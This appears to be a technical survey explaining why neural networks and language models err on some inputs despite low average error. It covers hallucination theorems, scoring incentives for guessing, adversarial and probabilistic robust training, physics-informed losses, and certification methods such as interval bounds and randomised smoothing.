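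The idea is a diagonal argument. Every program is a finite string, so one can list all possible language models as $h_1, h_2, h_3, \dots$ and all prompts as $s_1, s_2, s_3, \dots$. For the prompt $s_i$, declare the answers of the first $i$ models wrong and every other string acceptable:

$$\text{wrong answers to } s_i = \{h_1(s_i),\, h_2(s_i),\, \dots,\, h_i(s_i)\}.$$

Each prompt still has infinitely many acceptable answers, but the model $h_k$ is wrong on $s_k$ and every later prompt. More training data or a better architecture can't help, because the resulting model is already on the list.

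Suzuki and colleagues then proved that hallucinations can still be made as rare as one likes. If a model is trained on enough prompts from some distribution, all with acceptable answers, then with high probability its hallucination rate on new prompts from that distribution is below any chosen limit.

The two theorems don't conflict, because an infinite set can have a tiny probability. Suppose a random process picks the number 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. Infinitely many numbers are larger than 20, but together they have a probability of about one in a million. In the same way, a model can be wrong on infinitely many prompts that almost nobody enters.

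The two theorems illustrate the difference between uniform and average error. If the error is 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise, the first theorem implies that every model has a uniform error of 1. The second theorem concerns the average error.

Neither theorem does much to explain why actual chatbots invent facts. The first defines correct answers by an artificial rule, built to contradict every program. The rule must also count "I don't know" as wrong on infinitely many prompts, since a model that always gives this reply is on the list too. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system with a calculator and a fixed question-and-answer database would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else.

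The second theorem relies on a program that memorises its training examples word for word and returns an empty string for any other prompt. This works only if the training data contain practically every prompt that people are likely to enter. For an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, with just under 1% of prompts longer than 20 characters and an allowed hallucination rate of 2% with 98% confidence, the formula in the proof gives a requirement of about $8 \times 10^{33}$ examples.

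Suzuki and colleagues show that, without further assumptions about language, no method could do much better in the worst case. For ReLU networks of known size, a small average error required only a moderate number of samples, while a small uniform error required exponentially many. When the correct answers can follow any rule, even a small average error requires exponentially many samples. They conclude that practical hallucinations must come from the data or the algorithm. The theorem supports this in principle, but it does not establish which of the two causes hallucinations in any real model.

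### Facts that the training text leaves out

Kalai and colleagues offer an explanation closer to practice. It begins with the base model, which has learned to imitate a large body of text but has had no further training as an assistant. They show that producing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. Let $E$ be the set of plausible errors and $V$ the set of valid texts, and call a text valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. They test this classifier on a mixture of half valid texts and half random errors. If it is wrong with probability $\mathrm{err}_{\text{class}}$, the share of errors in the text that the model generates is at least

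$$2\,\mathrm{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to texts above the threshold and how often such texts occur in the training distribution. Standard training pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because otherwise the model could lower its loss just by scaling these probabilities up or down.

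Birthdays are a case where recognition fails. They follow no pattern, so nobody can tell the right date for an unfamiliar person from the 364 wrong ones. The number of people whom the training text never mentions is unknown, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate how often they will come up. Suppose each statement in the text concerns person $c$ with probability $\mu(c)$. Among $N$ statements, the expected share about people who appear exactly once is

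$$\sum_c \mu(c)\,\big(1-\mu(c)\big)^{N-1}.$$

This is also the probability that, after $N-1$ statements, the next one concerns somebody who has not appeared yet. If 20% of the birthday statements are about people who appear only once, about 20% of new questions will be about people who never appeared. The forced errors come from these questions.

By the resulting theorem, with a probability of at least 99%, a base model's error rate is at least the share of facts seen once, minus $\delta$ and two corrections, which for birthdays are $2/364$ and $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt N$. If 20% of facts are seen once and the model is perfectly calibrated, this minimum is 7.7% for a million training examples and 18% for a hundred million. Kalai and colleagues also show that an efficient algorithm can come close to the minimum, so a calibrated model need not do much worse.

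Lowering the loss doesn't remove these errors. Suppose the training text answers 80% of birthday questions with a date and the rest with "I don't know". For a person who isn't in the training text, the model with the lowest expected loss gives "I don't know" a probability of 20% and spreads the other 80% evenly over 365 dates, so it states a wrong date in 79.8% of cases. It has learned the distribution perfectly and still produces false details, like the diffusion model that draws a lesion in one scan per thousand.

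According to Kalai and colleagues' summary, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) proved that a similar conflict exists for broad classes of languages. A model that goes beyond repeating its training text must either produce some invalid text or fail to cover the full range of valid text. An earlier method by Hanneke and colleagues (2018) keeps hallucinations low with a reasonable amount of data, but it needs someone to identify which outputs are valid, and it takes too much computation to be practical.

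### Why models guess

Developers train base models further, partly to stop them from making false statements, and at that stage a model can answer "I don't know." Many models still guess, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to the usual way of grading answers. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a guess that is right with probability $p$ earns $p$ points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

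They examined ten widely used tests and found that nine grade this way and give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gives partial credit. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score of a guess becomes

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p > t$. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, so the model gains by answering only if it is more than 90% sure.

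The incentive follows from arithmetic, but how much of today's hallucination it explains is an empirical question. A survey of tests shows what developers reward in public comparisons, but not how a model would behave if trained under a different scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues also cite studies in which standard further training reduced some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories, so this stage isn't simply harmful.

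Grading also affects what a published hallucination rate means. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 32 wrong and declines to answer 8. Its hallucination rate is 32% of all questions, 35% of the questions it answered, or 80% of those it failed to answer correctly. The choice of questions also affects the rate. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) tested 29 models from five providers on its author's biography, in which he can recognise every false statement. The same model may have a very different rate on the life of one software researcher than on capital cities.

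### Are invented facts failures on rare inputs?

Questions about any one obscure person are rare, but together such people can make up a large share of the questions. In the example with 20% unknown people, about 200 of 1,000 random birthday questions would be about them. A model that always answers would get nearly all of these wrong, so its average error on them would be close to the maximum. Random testing would find these errors easily, whereas a million random tests would almost certainly miss the bad cube.

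These errors look rare when averaged over a wide enough distribution. If one request in 100,000 to a chatbot concerns an obscure person's birthday, errors on such questions hardly affect the average over all requests. But the same is true of any rare topic that a model handles very badly, including translation from Dinka. Adversarial examples are more puzzling because the classifier does well on cat photographs in general but fails on a slightly changed one.

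An unknown birthday is like the value of an unsampled grid cell in the proof of the sample-complexity bound, because samples from other cells don't reveal it. The two cases differ in how much probability the unsampled cells have. A few narrow cells barely affect the average error, whereas a fifth of all questions affects it noticeably. The uniform error is large in both cases.

Missing information can't explain every false statement. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" although the prompt contained the whole word. Kalai and colleagues attribute this mainly to a poor model for the task, since the network receives the word as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spells out the word and counts correctly. The remedy was a different way of computing the answer, as in the experiments where standard training failed to use information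 in the samples.

### One cause for hallucinations and adversarial examples?

*LLM Lies* (2023) proposed that hallucinations are a form of adversarial example, after finding that prompts made of random tokens can lead language models to state falsehoods. The Neural Uncertainty Principle, proposed in 2026, also connects hallucination with adversarial fragility.

Translations that go badly wrong after one word is inserted in the source support a connection between hallucinations and adversarial examples, because they meet the definition of an adversarial example almost exactly. Prompts of random tokens are weaker evidence because, like random static given to an image classifier, they have no correct output. They show that a model produces confident text when a prompt is far from ordinary, but not that a small change to a prompt would turn a correct answer into a false one.

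If fragility were the general cause, some small change to the prompt should correct most hallucinations. Rewording the question cannot correct a birthday the model does not know, because it does not supply the date. DeepSeek-V3 also got a birthday wrong on an unmodified prompt.

Measurements of the two problems also differ. In the languages with the most training text, the 2023 version of ChatGPT produced no hallucinations after small changes to the source. Two years later, Kalai and colleagues asked a newer ChatGPT for the title of one author's dissertation, and it confidently gave a wrong title and a wrong year. Search tools can supply some such missing facts. Kalai and colleagues add that some questions have no available answer, so accuracy can't reach 100%, although a model can still avoid a false statement by abstaining. Training a model to ignore typing errors would neither supply missing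 facts nor make it abstain, so it could still give the same wrong date for every spelling of the question.

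## Can training target the largest error instead of the average?

Ordinary training lowers the average error, and correcting a large error in a tiny region barely changes that average. Several methods minimise a different quantity. The best known is adversarial training, which applies the worst small change found for each example and trains the network on the changed example instead of the original.

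These methods can remove spikes that a network has added, but they can't reveal spikes in the correct function that the network has missed, because changing the objective adds no information about that function. The sample-complexity bound for ReLU networks applies to all these methods unless further assumptions about the correct function exclude narrow spikes.

### An average of local maxima

For numerical outputs, Imaizumi (2023), in *Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression*, writes the adversarial training objective as

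$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|x'-X_i\|_\infty\le h}\big(Y_i-f(x')\big)^2,$$

where $X_i$ is a training input, $Y_i$ is the output measured there and $h$ limits the change to each coordinate. Training alternates between two steps. Gradient ascent moves each input within its box to raise the loss, and then an update of the weights lowers the loss at the moved inputs.

The sum is still an average over training inputs, and only the inner step involves a maximum. If the correct output at $x'$ replaced $Y_i$, the objective would estimate

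$$\mathbb{E}_X\Big[\max_{\|x'-X\|_\infty\le h} e(x')^2\Big].$$

At $h=0$ this is the squared $L^2$ error. At $h=1$ every box covers the whole unit cube, so it is the squared uniform error.

The ten-dimensional network is wrong by 1 on a cube of side 0.1. If that cube is not close to the edge of the domain and $h=0.1$, a box touches it when the box's centre lies in a cube of side 0.3. A random training input falls there with probability $0.3^{10}$, or about 6 in a million. The error region now counts 59,000 times as much as in the ordinary average.

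Gradient ascent would still miss that error, because the error is zero everywhere outside the cube and so has no slope to follow. In practice, the inner maximum that training computes is therefore only a lower bound on the true one.

Imaizumi also proves that a small average of local maxima limits the uniform error. Let the largest error be $E$, at some input $x^*$. Every box whose centre lies within $h$ of $x^*$ contains $x^*$. For uniformly distributed inputs, such centres have a probability of at least $h^d$, even if $x^*$ is in a corner. Hence

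$$E \le h^{-d/2}\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_X\big[\max_{\|x'-X\|_\infty\le h} e(x')^2\big]\Big)^{1/2}.$$

This conversion doesn't depend on how steep the network is, unlike the one from average to uniform error. But the factor $h^{-d/2}$ grows quickly with the dimension. For $h=1/8$, it is about 3 in one dimension and 32,768 in ten.

### When the correct function has a higher loss

The objective compares the network's output at the moved input $x'$ with an output measured at the original input. This is harmless if a small change to the input leaves the correct output the same, as with the label of a photograph. But if the correct output is a number that changes with the input, a wrong function can score better on the objective than the correct one.

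Suppose the correct output zigzags between 0 and 1, and each rise or fall takes a distance of $h$. Every box then contains inputs whose correct outputs cover the whole range from 0 to 1. Where the correct output is $y$, the correct function has a worst squared gap of $\max(y,1-y)^2$, which averages 7/12. A network that always returns 1/2 has a worst squared gap of $(y-1/2)^2$, which averages 1/12. The constant network still has the smaller average with more samples.

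Imaizumi proves that such failures can persist no matter how much data there is. For some choice of target, noise, input distribution and box size, the $L^2$ error stays above a fixed constant with probability at least one half, for any architecture and any sample size of at least three. The uniform error therefore doesn't converge either.

The correction replaces $Y_i$ with an estimate $\hat Y(x')$ of the correct output at the moved input:

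$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|x'-X_i\|_\infty\le h}\big(\hat Y(x')-f(x')\big)^2.$$

For example, $\hat Y(x')$ can be the average of the outputs measured at the samples nearest to $x'$. When the search moves the input, the target output now changes too.

Imaizumi proves that the corrected version reaches the best possible rate for the uniform error, $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ up to logarithmic factors, where $\beta$ is the smoothness of the target, roughly the number of bounded derivatives. In ten dimensions with $\beta=10$, halving the error takes about 8 times as much data. Ding and colleagues show that ordinary least squares with ReLU networks can need about 2,000 times as much. With $\beta=1$, even the corrected version needs about 4,000 times as much. The fast rate doesn't conflict with the sample-complexity bound, because that bound depends on narrow spikes, which a very smooth target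 can't have.

The proof assumes that training finds both the best network and the exact inner maxima, that the training inputs cover the whole cube, and that $\hat Y$ converges to the correct function in the uniform norm. Nearest-neighbour averages converge this way for $\beta$ up to 1, and a Bayesian spline method does so for smoother targets. The network's uniform accuracy therefore comes from an older, simpler estimator. Imaizumi's error bound also multiplies that estimator's squared error by $h^{-2d}$, about $10^{18}$ for $h=1/8$ in ten dimensions. The result shows that adversarial training can make a network uniformly accurate, but not that the network is better than the simpler estimator.

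Imaizumi tested the methods on functions of one, two and seven variables, with 400 to 1,600 noisy samples. In nearly all cases, the largest error of corrected adversarial training fell steadily as the sample grew. With least squares, it fell more slowly or not at all. Adversarial training without the correction sometimes did just as well, so the bias depends on the target function.

These largest errors are the highest found at 10,000 random points. In seven dimensions, that many points miss a given cube of side 0.25 about half the time. The simulations also averaged over only three neighbours, whereas the theory requires the number of neighbours to grow with the sample size so that the noise averages out.

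### The best possible error under attack

Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, asked how well any method could do if an attacker may move each future input by a distance of up to $r$. They compare the estimate at the moved input with the correct output at the original one. For targets with $\beta\ge1$, the best achievable error in the worst case is of the order

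$$r + n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}.$$

More data can't reduce the first term, because the correct output itself can change by about $r$ over that distance. The second term is the rate without an attack. Attacks therefore don't change the rate until $r$ reaches about $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$. In ten dimensions with $\beta=10$ and a million samples, this threshold is about 0.01, up to a constant factor.

The formula holds for the $L^q$ error with any finite $q$. For the largest error over all inputs, the second term gets worse only by a logarithmic factor. So for smooth targets and noisy data, the best uniform error shrinks almost as fast as the best average error. But for arbitrary ReLU networks, achieving a small uniform error can take exponentially more samples than achieving a small average error.

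An optimal average error doesn't guarantee robustness. Peng and Yang give the example of an estimator on the interval from 0 to 1 that fails at $e^n$ equally spaced points and is accurate everywhere else. The bad points have a total length of zero, so the $L^2$ error can be optimal. But an attacker who can move inputs by just $e^{-n}$ can always reach a bad point, so the error under attack never shrinks.

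The optimal method in Peng and Yang's proof divides the cube into cells and fits a polynomial near the centre of each, using samples from a window at least about as wide as the attack. This method isn't a neural network, and they leave open whether adversarial training can also be optimal.

### Samples for adversarial training

An average of local maxima requires far fewer samples than a guarantee for every input. The reason lies in the covering number, the smallest number of functions needed so that every network of a given size is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of one of them everywhere. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, showed in November 2026 that for fully connected ReLU networks this number grows like

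$$\varepsilon^{-(S-H)},$$

where $S$ is the number of coefficients and $H$ the number of hidden units. They also proved a lower bound with the same exponent. Each hidden unit removes one coefficient from the count because doubling its incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged.

If two networks differ by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere, their largest losses within any box are also close. The earlier counting argument for the $L^2$ error, which used a finite list of candidates, therefore extends to the adversarial loss. For the fifteen-dimensional network with 11,116 coefficients, $S-H$ is 10,846. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and changes no faster than the output, and training finds the exact optimum. Then, by the bound of Deng and colleagues, about 140 billion training examples are enough to bring the expected adversarial loss within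 0.1 of the lowest that any network of this size can achieve. Achieving a uniform error below 1/2 on the same class took more than $10^{146}$ samples.

Here the uniform norm measures the distance between two networks, not the trained network's error. The adversarial loss is still an average over inputs, so it can be small even if the network fails badly in a few boxes.

### Ignoring a small share of the changes

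Some objectives lie between training on random noise and training on the worst change. According to Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Rice and colleagues proposed in 2021 to use the $L^q$ norm of the loss $\ell$ over random changes $\delta$ within the box:

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell(f(x+\delta),y)^q]\big)^{1/q}.$$

A larger $q$ gives more weight to small regions where the loss is high, but simple random sampling needs about a million draws to hit a region that fills a millionth of the box. Rice and colleagues used a more elaborate sampling method, and Robey and colleagues point out that there is still no efficient way to compute the norm during training.

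Robey and colleagues allow the network to fail on a small share $\rho$ of the changes. An input counts as an error only if

$$\mathbb{P}_\delta\big[f(x+\delta)\ne y\big] > \rho.$$

The training objective replaces this condition with the average loss over the fraction $\rho$ of changes that cause the highest loss, estimated from random samples. This takes considerably less computation than adversarial training.

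Allowing a small share $\rho$ of changes to cause errors can also make learning easier in theory. For two Gaussian classes and changes of limited Euclidean length, the best linear classifier loses accuracy under worst-case changes, and this loss doesn't vanish as the dimension $d$ grows. For any fixed $\rho$ above zero, the loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$, because a random change has only a small component perpendicular to the boundary. Robey and colleagues construct problems where tolerating a small share of failures takes no more samples than ordinary learning, while full robustness takes far more.

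The CIFAR-10 experiment allowed changes of up to 8/255 in each colour value. The last column gives the share of pictures that the network labelled correctly under at least 99% of the random changes.

| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correct for 99% of random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 1.3% | 79.2% |
| $L^q$ norm | 85.1% | 3.2% | 74.8% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.4% | 47.1% | 82.3% |
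| Adversarial (DALE) | 84.8% | 50.0% | 82.9% |
| Probabilistic | 93.8% | 0.7% | 88.6% |

PGD, or projected gradient descent, searches for the worst change by taking repeated gradient steps. DALE, a later variant, had the highest accuracy under attack in the comparison. Probabilistic training did best against random changes and kept nearly all ordinary accuracy, but it gave no protection against an attacker. Random changes as small as an attacker's rarely cause errors, so nearly all adversarial examples can fit within the 1% of changes that the method excludes. Reducing $\rho$ raised accuracy under attack but lowered ordinary accuracy.

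Adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by about ten percentage points on CIFAR-10, but the drop varies between datasets. On photographs of house numbers, DALE reached 52.0% accuracy under attack and lost only 0.6 points of ordinary accuracy. On handwritten digits, PGD training reached 94.5% under attack and lost 0.2 points. These results date from 2022, so they illustrate the trade-off, not the best performance as of late 2026. The accuracies under attack are also upper limits on the networks' true robust accuracy, because the test attack may have missed some errors.

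### Equations for which the average is not enough

A physics-informed network learns to solve a differential equation without any solution values to train on. Training substitutes the network's output into the equation at many points and reduces the residual, the amount by which the equation fails to hold. The usual loss is the mean squared residual, but the goal is a small error in the solution itself.

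In *Is L^2 Physics-Informed Loss Always Suitable for Training Physics-Informed Neural Network?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations, whose solution $u(x,t)$ is the lowest expected cost of steering a randomly disturbed system from state $x$ at time $t$ until a deadline. They proved that for some of these equations, a function can have an arbitrarily small $L^p$ residual and still be arbitrarily far from the solution, for any $p$ up to $n/4$, where $n$ is now the number of coordinates of the state. With eight or more coordinates, this includes the usual loss with $p=2$.

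In 100 dimensions, a cube of side 1/2 has a volume of $2^{-100}$. A residual of $2^{50}$, about $10^{15}$, throughout that cube and zero elsewhere has an $L^2$ norm of only 1. An $L^{50}$ norm of 1 would limit a constant residual on the same cube to 4.

Wang and colleagues also proved that, for a wide class of these equations, a small residual does guarantee an accurate solution if $p$ grows in proportion to $n$ and a similar exponent for the condition at the deadline is also large enough. The largest residual meets these requirements in any dimension, so they trained on an approximation of it. For each update of the weights, they start from random points, move them in 20 gradient steps towards larger residuals and then adjust the weights to lower the mean squared residual there.

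They tested this on the equation

$$\partial_t u + \Delta u - \|\nabla u\|^2 = 0,$$

which has a known solution. The table gives the average error relative to the size of the solution in 100 dimensions.

| Training loss | Relative $L^1$ error |
|---|---|
| $L^2$ residual | 3.47% |
| $L^4$ residual | 2.42% |
| $L^8$ residual | 53.55% |
| $L^{16}$ residual | 113.24% |
| Search for large residuals | 0.27% |

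In 250 dimensions, the search reduced the error from 6.74% to 0.95%. An error measure that also covers the solution's gradient fell from 17.5% to 4.4%.

Directly minimising a high power of the residual failed, even though the theory favours a large $p$. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the optimisation. It is probably difficult partly because a few points dominate each update. With $p=16$, a residual twice as large as another has $2^{15}$, or about 33,000, times as much influence on the gradient, compared with twice as much for $p=2$. The search avoids this because training then minimises an ordinary mean square over points where the residual is already large.

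The inner search isn't guaranteed to find the maximum, and the result depends heavily on its settings. With 20 steps, quadrupling the step size raised the error from 0.27% to 8.8%, which is worse than with the ordinary loss. All methods in the main comparison used the same number of weight updates, but the search made each update require more computation. Wang and colleagues measured average errors of the solution, so their experiment doesn't establish its largest error.

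Because the residual can be computed from the equation at any point, extra training points require only more computing time. In ordinary regression, each new point needs another measurement of the correct output. But checking finitely many points leaves the gaps between them unchecked, and the sample-complexity bound still applies if the equation is known only from values at sampled points.

### Fitting the remaining error

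Mulle, Kang and Gong (2026), in *HiPreNets*, approach the largest error in stages. They train a small network $f_0$, compute the remaining error $u-f_0$ and divide it by its largest absolute value $e_0$. A second network $g_0$ learns this rescaled error, and the combined prediction is

$$f_1 = f_0 + e_0\,g_0.$$

If $g_0$ is within $\epsilon_0$ of the rescaled error everywhere, the new uniform error is $\epsilon_0 e_0$. Each repetition multiplies the uniform error by another such factor. A stage reduces the error if its factor is below 1, but Mulle and colleagues can check this only at the samples, and they don't guarantee that the procedure converges.

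They tested the method on five formulas from physics with two to six variables, using a million training samples for each. For the formula $a(1/b-1)$, three added networks reduced the root mean squared error about 13-fold, from $3.4\times10^{-5}$ to $2.6\times10^{-6}$, but the largest error fell only about fivefold, from 0.0099 to 0.0020. The remaining error became more jagged with each stage, often with peaks along the boundary of the domain, and fitting those peaks would have reduced the mean squared loss only slightly. Making the later networks wider usually helped. But for the formula $\arcsin(n\sin\theta)$, wider networks lowered the root mean squared error from $8.1\times10^{-5}$ to $3.0\times10^{-5}$ while the largest error more than doubled, from 0.0065 to 0.015.

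Mulle and colleagues then tried two ways of emphasising large errors. The first, a weighted loss, multiplies the squared error at each sample by $1+|r|$, where $r$ is the rescaled error left by the previous stages. Since $|r|$ is at most 1, the worst sample gets at most twice the weight of a perfectly fitted one. The second, weighted sampling, selects training points with probability proportional to $|r|$. The table gives the largest error on a million validation points.

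| Formula (number of variables) | Mean squared loss | Weighted loss | Weighted sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal density (2) | $1.3\times10^{-9}$ | $5.3\times10^{-10}$ | $8.1\times10^{-11}$ |
| Gravitational force (6) | $9.8\times10^{-5}$ | $3.7\times10^{-5}$ | $8.7\times10^{-5}$ |
| $a(1/b-1)$ (2) | $1.6\times10^{-4}$ | $4.5\times10^{-4}$ | $2.5\times10^{-4}$ |
| $\arcsin(n\sin\theta)$ (2) | 0.015 | 0.0081 | 0.0020 |
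| Law of cosines (3) | 0.0015 | 0.0025 | 0.0036 |

Each method lowered the largest error for three of the five formulas and raised it for the other two. Mulle and colleagues suggest that both methods can overfit to a few points with large errors.

Mulle and colleagues also tried a more targeted repair. They found the validation point with the largest error and trained a small extra network on its neighbourhood. For $a(1/b-1)$, this reduced the largest validation error by 93%, from $2.3\times10^{-5}$ to $1.6\times10^{-6}$. On a million new test points, the largest error fell by only 11%, from $2.1\times10^{-4}$ to $1.9\times10^{-4}$. The worst test point lay in the repaired neighbourhood, but its error was nine times as large as any in the validation set. To prevent wild predictions, they had capped the correction at the largest validation error, so it could remove only a small part of the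 test error.

For the law of cosines, the largest error occurred in one of two separate corners of the domain, depending on the random sample. Repairing the error in one corner raised the largest test error from 0.00096 to 0.0014. Repairing the two worst spots one after the other lowered it to 0.00089.

The ninefold difference for $a(1/b-1)$ arose between two random samples of a million points each, in only two dimensions. Before the repair, the worst test point alone accounted for 88% of the mean squared error on the test set, so even the measured average depended mostly on whether a sample happened to include one rare point.

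## Can a trained model be guaranteed correct on every input?

A guarantee requires an upper bound on a model's largest error, which can't be found from test results alone. But a developer who knows all the weights of a trained network can calculate what it does between the test points. The result is a certificate, a proof that the output has some property for every input in a stated set. The set may be a small neighbourhood of one picture or a whole domain, and the property may be correctness or only stability.

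### Interval bounds around one input

Interval bound propagation pushes a whole box of inputs through the network at once and records the range of values that each unit can take. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule for one layer. If the layer's inputs have centres $\mu$ and half-widths $r$, its outputs before the activation have

$$\text{centres } W\mu + b \quad\text{and half-widths } |W|\,r,$$

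where $W$ holds the weights, $b$ the biases and $|W|$ the absolute values of the weights. ReLU never falls when its input rises, so applying it to both ends of a range gives the new range.

Take a network with two inputs and two ReLU units,

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2), \qquad f = h_1 - h_2 - 0.45,$$

which labels an input "cat" if $f$ is positive. At the input (0.6, 0.4) the output is $1.0 - 0.2 - 0.45 = 0.35$. Suppose an attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.1.

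1. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ has centre 1.0 and half-width 0.2, so $h_1$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2.
2. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ has centre 0.2 and half-width 0.2, so $h_2$ lies between 0 and 0.4.
3. The output is therefore at least $0.8 - 0.4 - 0.45 = -0.05$ and at most $1.2 - 0 - 0.45 = 0.75$.

The lower bound is negative, so the interval method gives no certificate. Yet no attack of this size can succeed, because throughout the box $x_1$ cancels out and $f = 2x_2 - 0.45$, which lies between 0.15 and 0.55. The interval method's lower bound is too low because it combines the lowest $h_1$ with the highest $h_2$, although no single input produces both.

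Cutting the box into smaller ones reduces the loss. With four boxes of half the width, the lower bounds are 0.05 for two and 0.25 for the other two, so together they certify the original box. For large networks, the number of pieces can become unmanageable. A complete verifier always either proves that the label is stable or finds a counterexample. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, recall a proof that this task is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and no known algorithm does it in polynomial time for every network. Practical verifiers therefore sometimes return "unknown".

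A second kind of certificate uses the Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how fast the class scores can change. If the highest score exceeds the runner-up by a margin $M$, no change with a Euclidean length below

$$\frac{M}{L\sqrt2}$$

can alter the label. Computing this takes a single pass through the network, but the usual estimate of $L$ for an ordinary network is so high that the certified radius is nearly zero. Developers therefore build networks whose layers each have a constant of at most 1. The attention layers in today's language models have no finite Lipschitz constant, and according to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

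### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing works for any classifier and doesn't need access to its weights. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. This vote defines a "smoothed" classifier, and the certificate applies only to that classifier.

Suppose a share $p$ of all noisy copies would get the label "cat". Moving the picture by a distance $r$ moves the whole cloud of copies with it. As in the isoperimetric argument, the worst case is a flat boundary. It leaves a share of

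$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac r\sigma\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function. "Cat" therefore keeps its majority for every $r$ below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses typical settings for CIFAR-10, with $\sigma = 0.25$, 10,000 noisy copies and a 0.1% chance of an unjustified certificate. If 9,900 of the copies get the label "cat", the true share is at least 98.65% with 99.9% confidence, and the certified radius is $0.25 \times 2.21 \approx 0.55$. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the radius is only 0.80, because the sample could have missed a small share of copies that would get a different label. If a million copies all got the same label, the radius would be 1.09.

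The certified region is a ball, so it gives less protection against attacks that change every colour value. A ball of radius 0.55 around a CIFAR-10 picture contains a box that allows changes of only $0.55/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.01$ per value. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes this kind of conversion from ball to box as a route to strong certificates for such attacks, despite the lost protection.

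### How much current classifiers can certify

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model labels correctly with a certificate of the stated radius. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports some of the best results that hold with certainty rather than with high probability. Its networks combine distance-preserving matrices, shifts of the picture and an activation based on absolute values, so the Lipschitz constant never exceeds 1. The CIFAR-10 network has 512 million parameters and was trained partly on synthetic pictures. The ImageNet networks, one for each radius, have 2 billion parameters each.

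| Dataset | Certified Euclidean radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 (36/255) | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.28 (72/255) | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 (108/255) | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 (36/255) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The previous best figure for ImageNet at radius 1 in the comparison was 14.2%. Accuracy kept improving as the networks grew, but the radii are small. A change of length 0.14 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture alters each colour value by less than one of its 255 steps.

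Results for attacks that limit the change to each colour value are harder to compare. For CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz-based methods the unquestioned state of the art. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) found that researchers had tuned interval-based methods on the test set, which substantially inflated the published accuracies. The certificates remain valid for the pictures tested, but a smaller share of new pictures would get one.

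Certificates of this kind prove that a model's answer is stable, not that it is correct. As Brau and colleagues stress, a model that is confidently wrong about a picture can still be certified to give the same wrong answer throughout the neighbourhood. Certified accuracy excludes such cases by checking answers against the test set's labels. A new picture from a user has no label, so its certificate can't show whether the answer is right.

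The certificates also cover very little of the domain. Ten thousand balls of radius 0.14 fill less than $10^{-6000}$ of the cube of possible CIFAR-10 pictures. Most of that cube is static, so this fraction overstates the problem. But two different photographs of the same cat are usually much further apart than 0.14, so a certificate for one usually does not cover the other.

### Certificates for a whole domain

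Interval bounds can cover the whole domain if it has only a few dimensions. *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* uses them to compute guaranteed upper and lower bounds on $L^p$ norms, the averages that define $L^p$ errors.

The method starts with a single box that contains the whole domain. Interval bounds give a lowest and a highest possible value of the integrand $|f|^p$ on the box, and multiplying each by the box's volume gives limits on the integral. The gap between these limits is the uncertainty. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

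1. Rank the boxes by their gaps and mark the worst ones, until they account for a share $\theta$ of the total gap.
2. Cut the marked boxes into smaller ones.
3. Compute new bounds on the pieces and add up all the gaps.

If cutting reduces the gap of every marked box to at most a fraction $\rho$ of its old size, each round multiplies the total gap by at most

$$1 - \theta(1 - \rho).$$

With $\theta = \rho = 0.5$ this factor is 0.75, so about 24 rounds shrink the gap a thousandfold. For ReLU networks, the algorithm can also detect some boxes on which the network is linear and integrate exactly over them.

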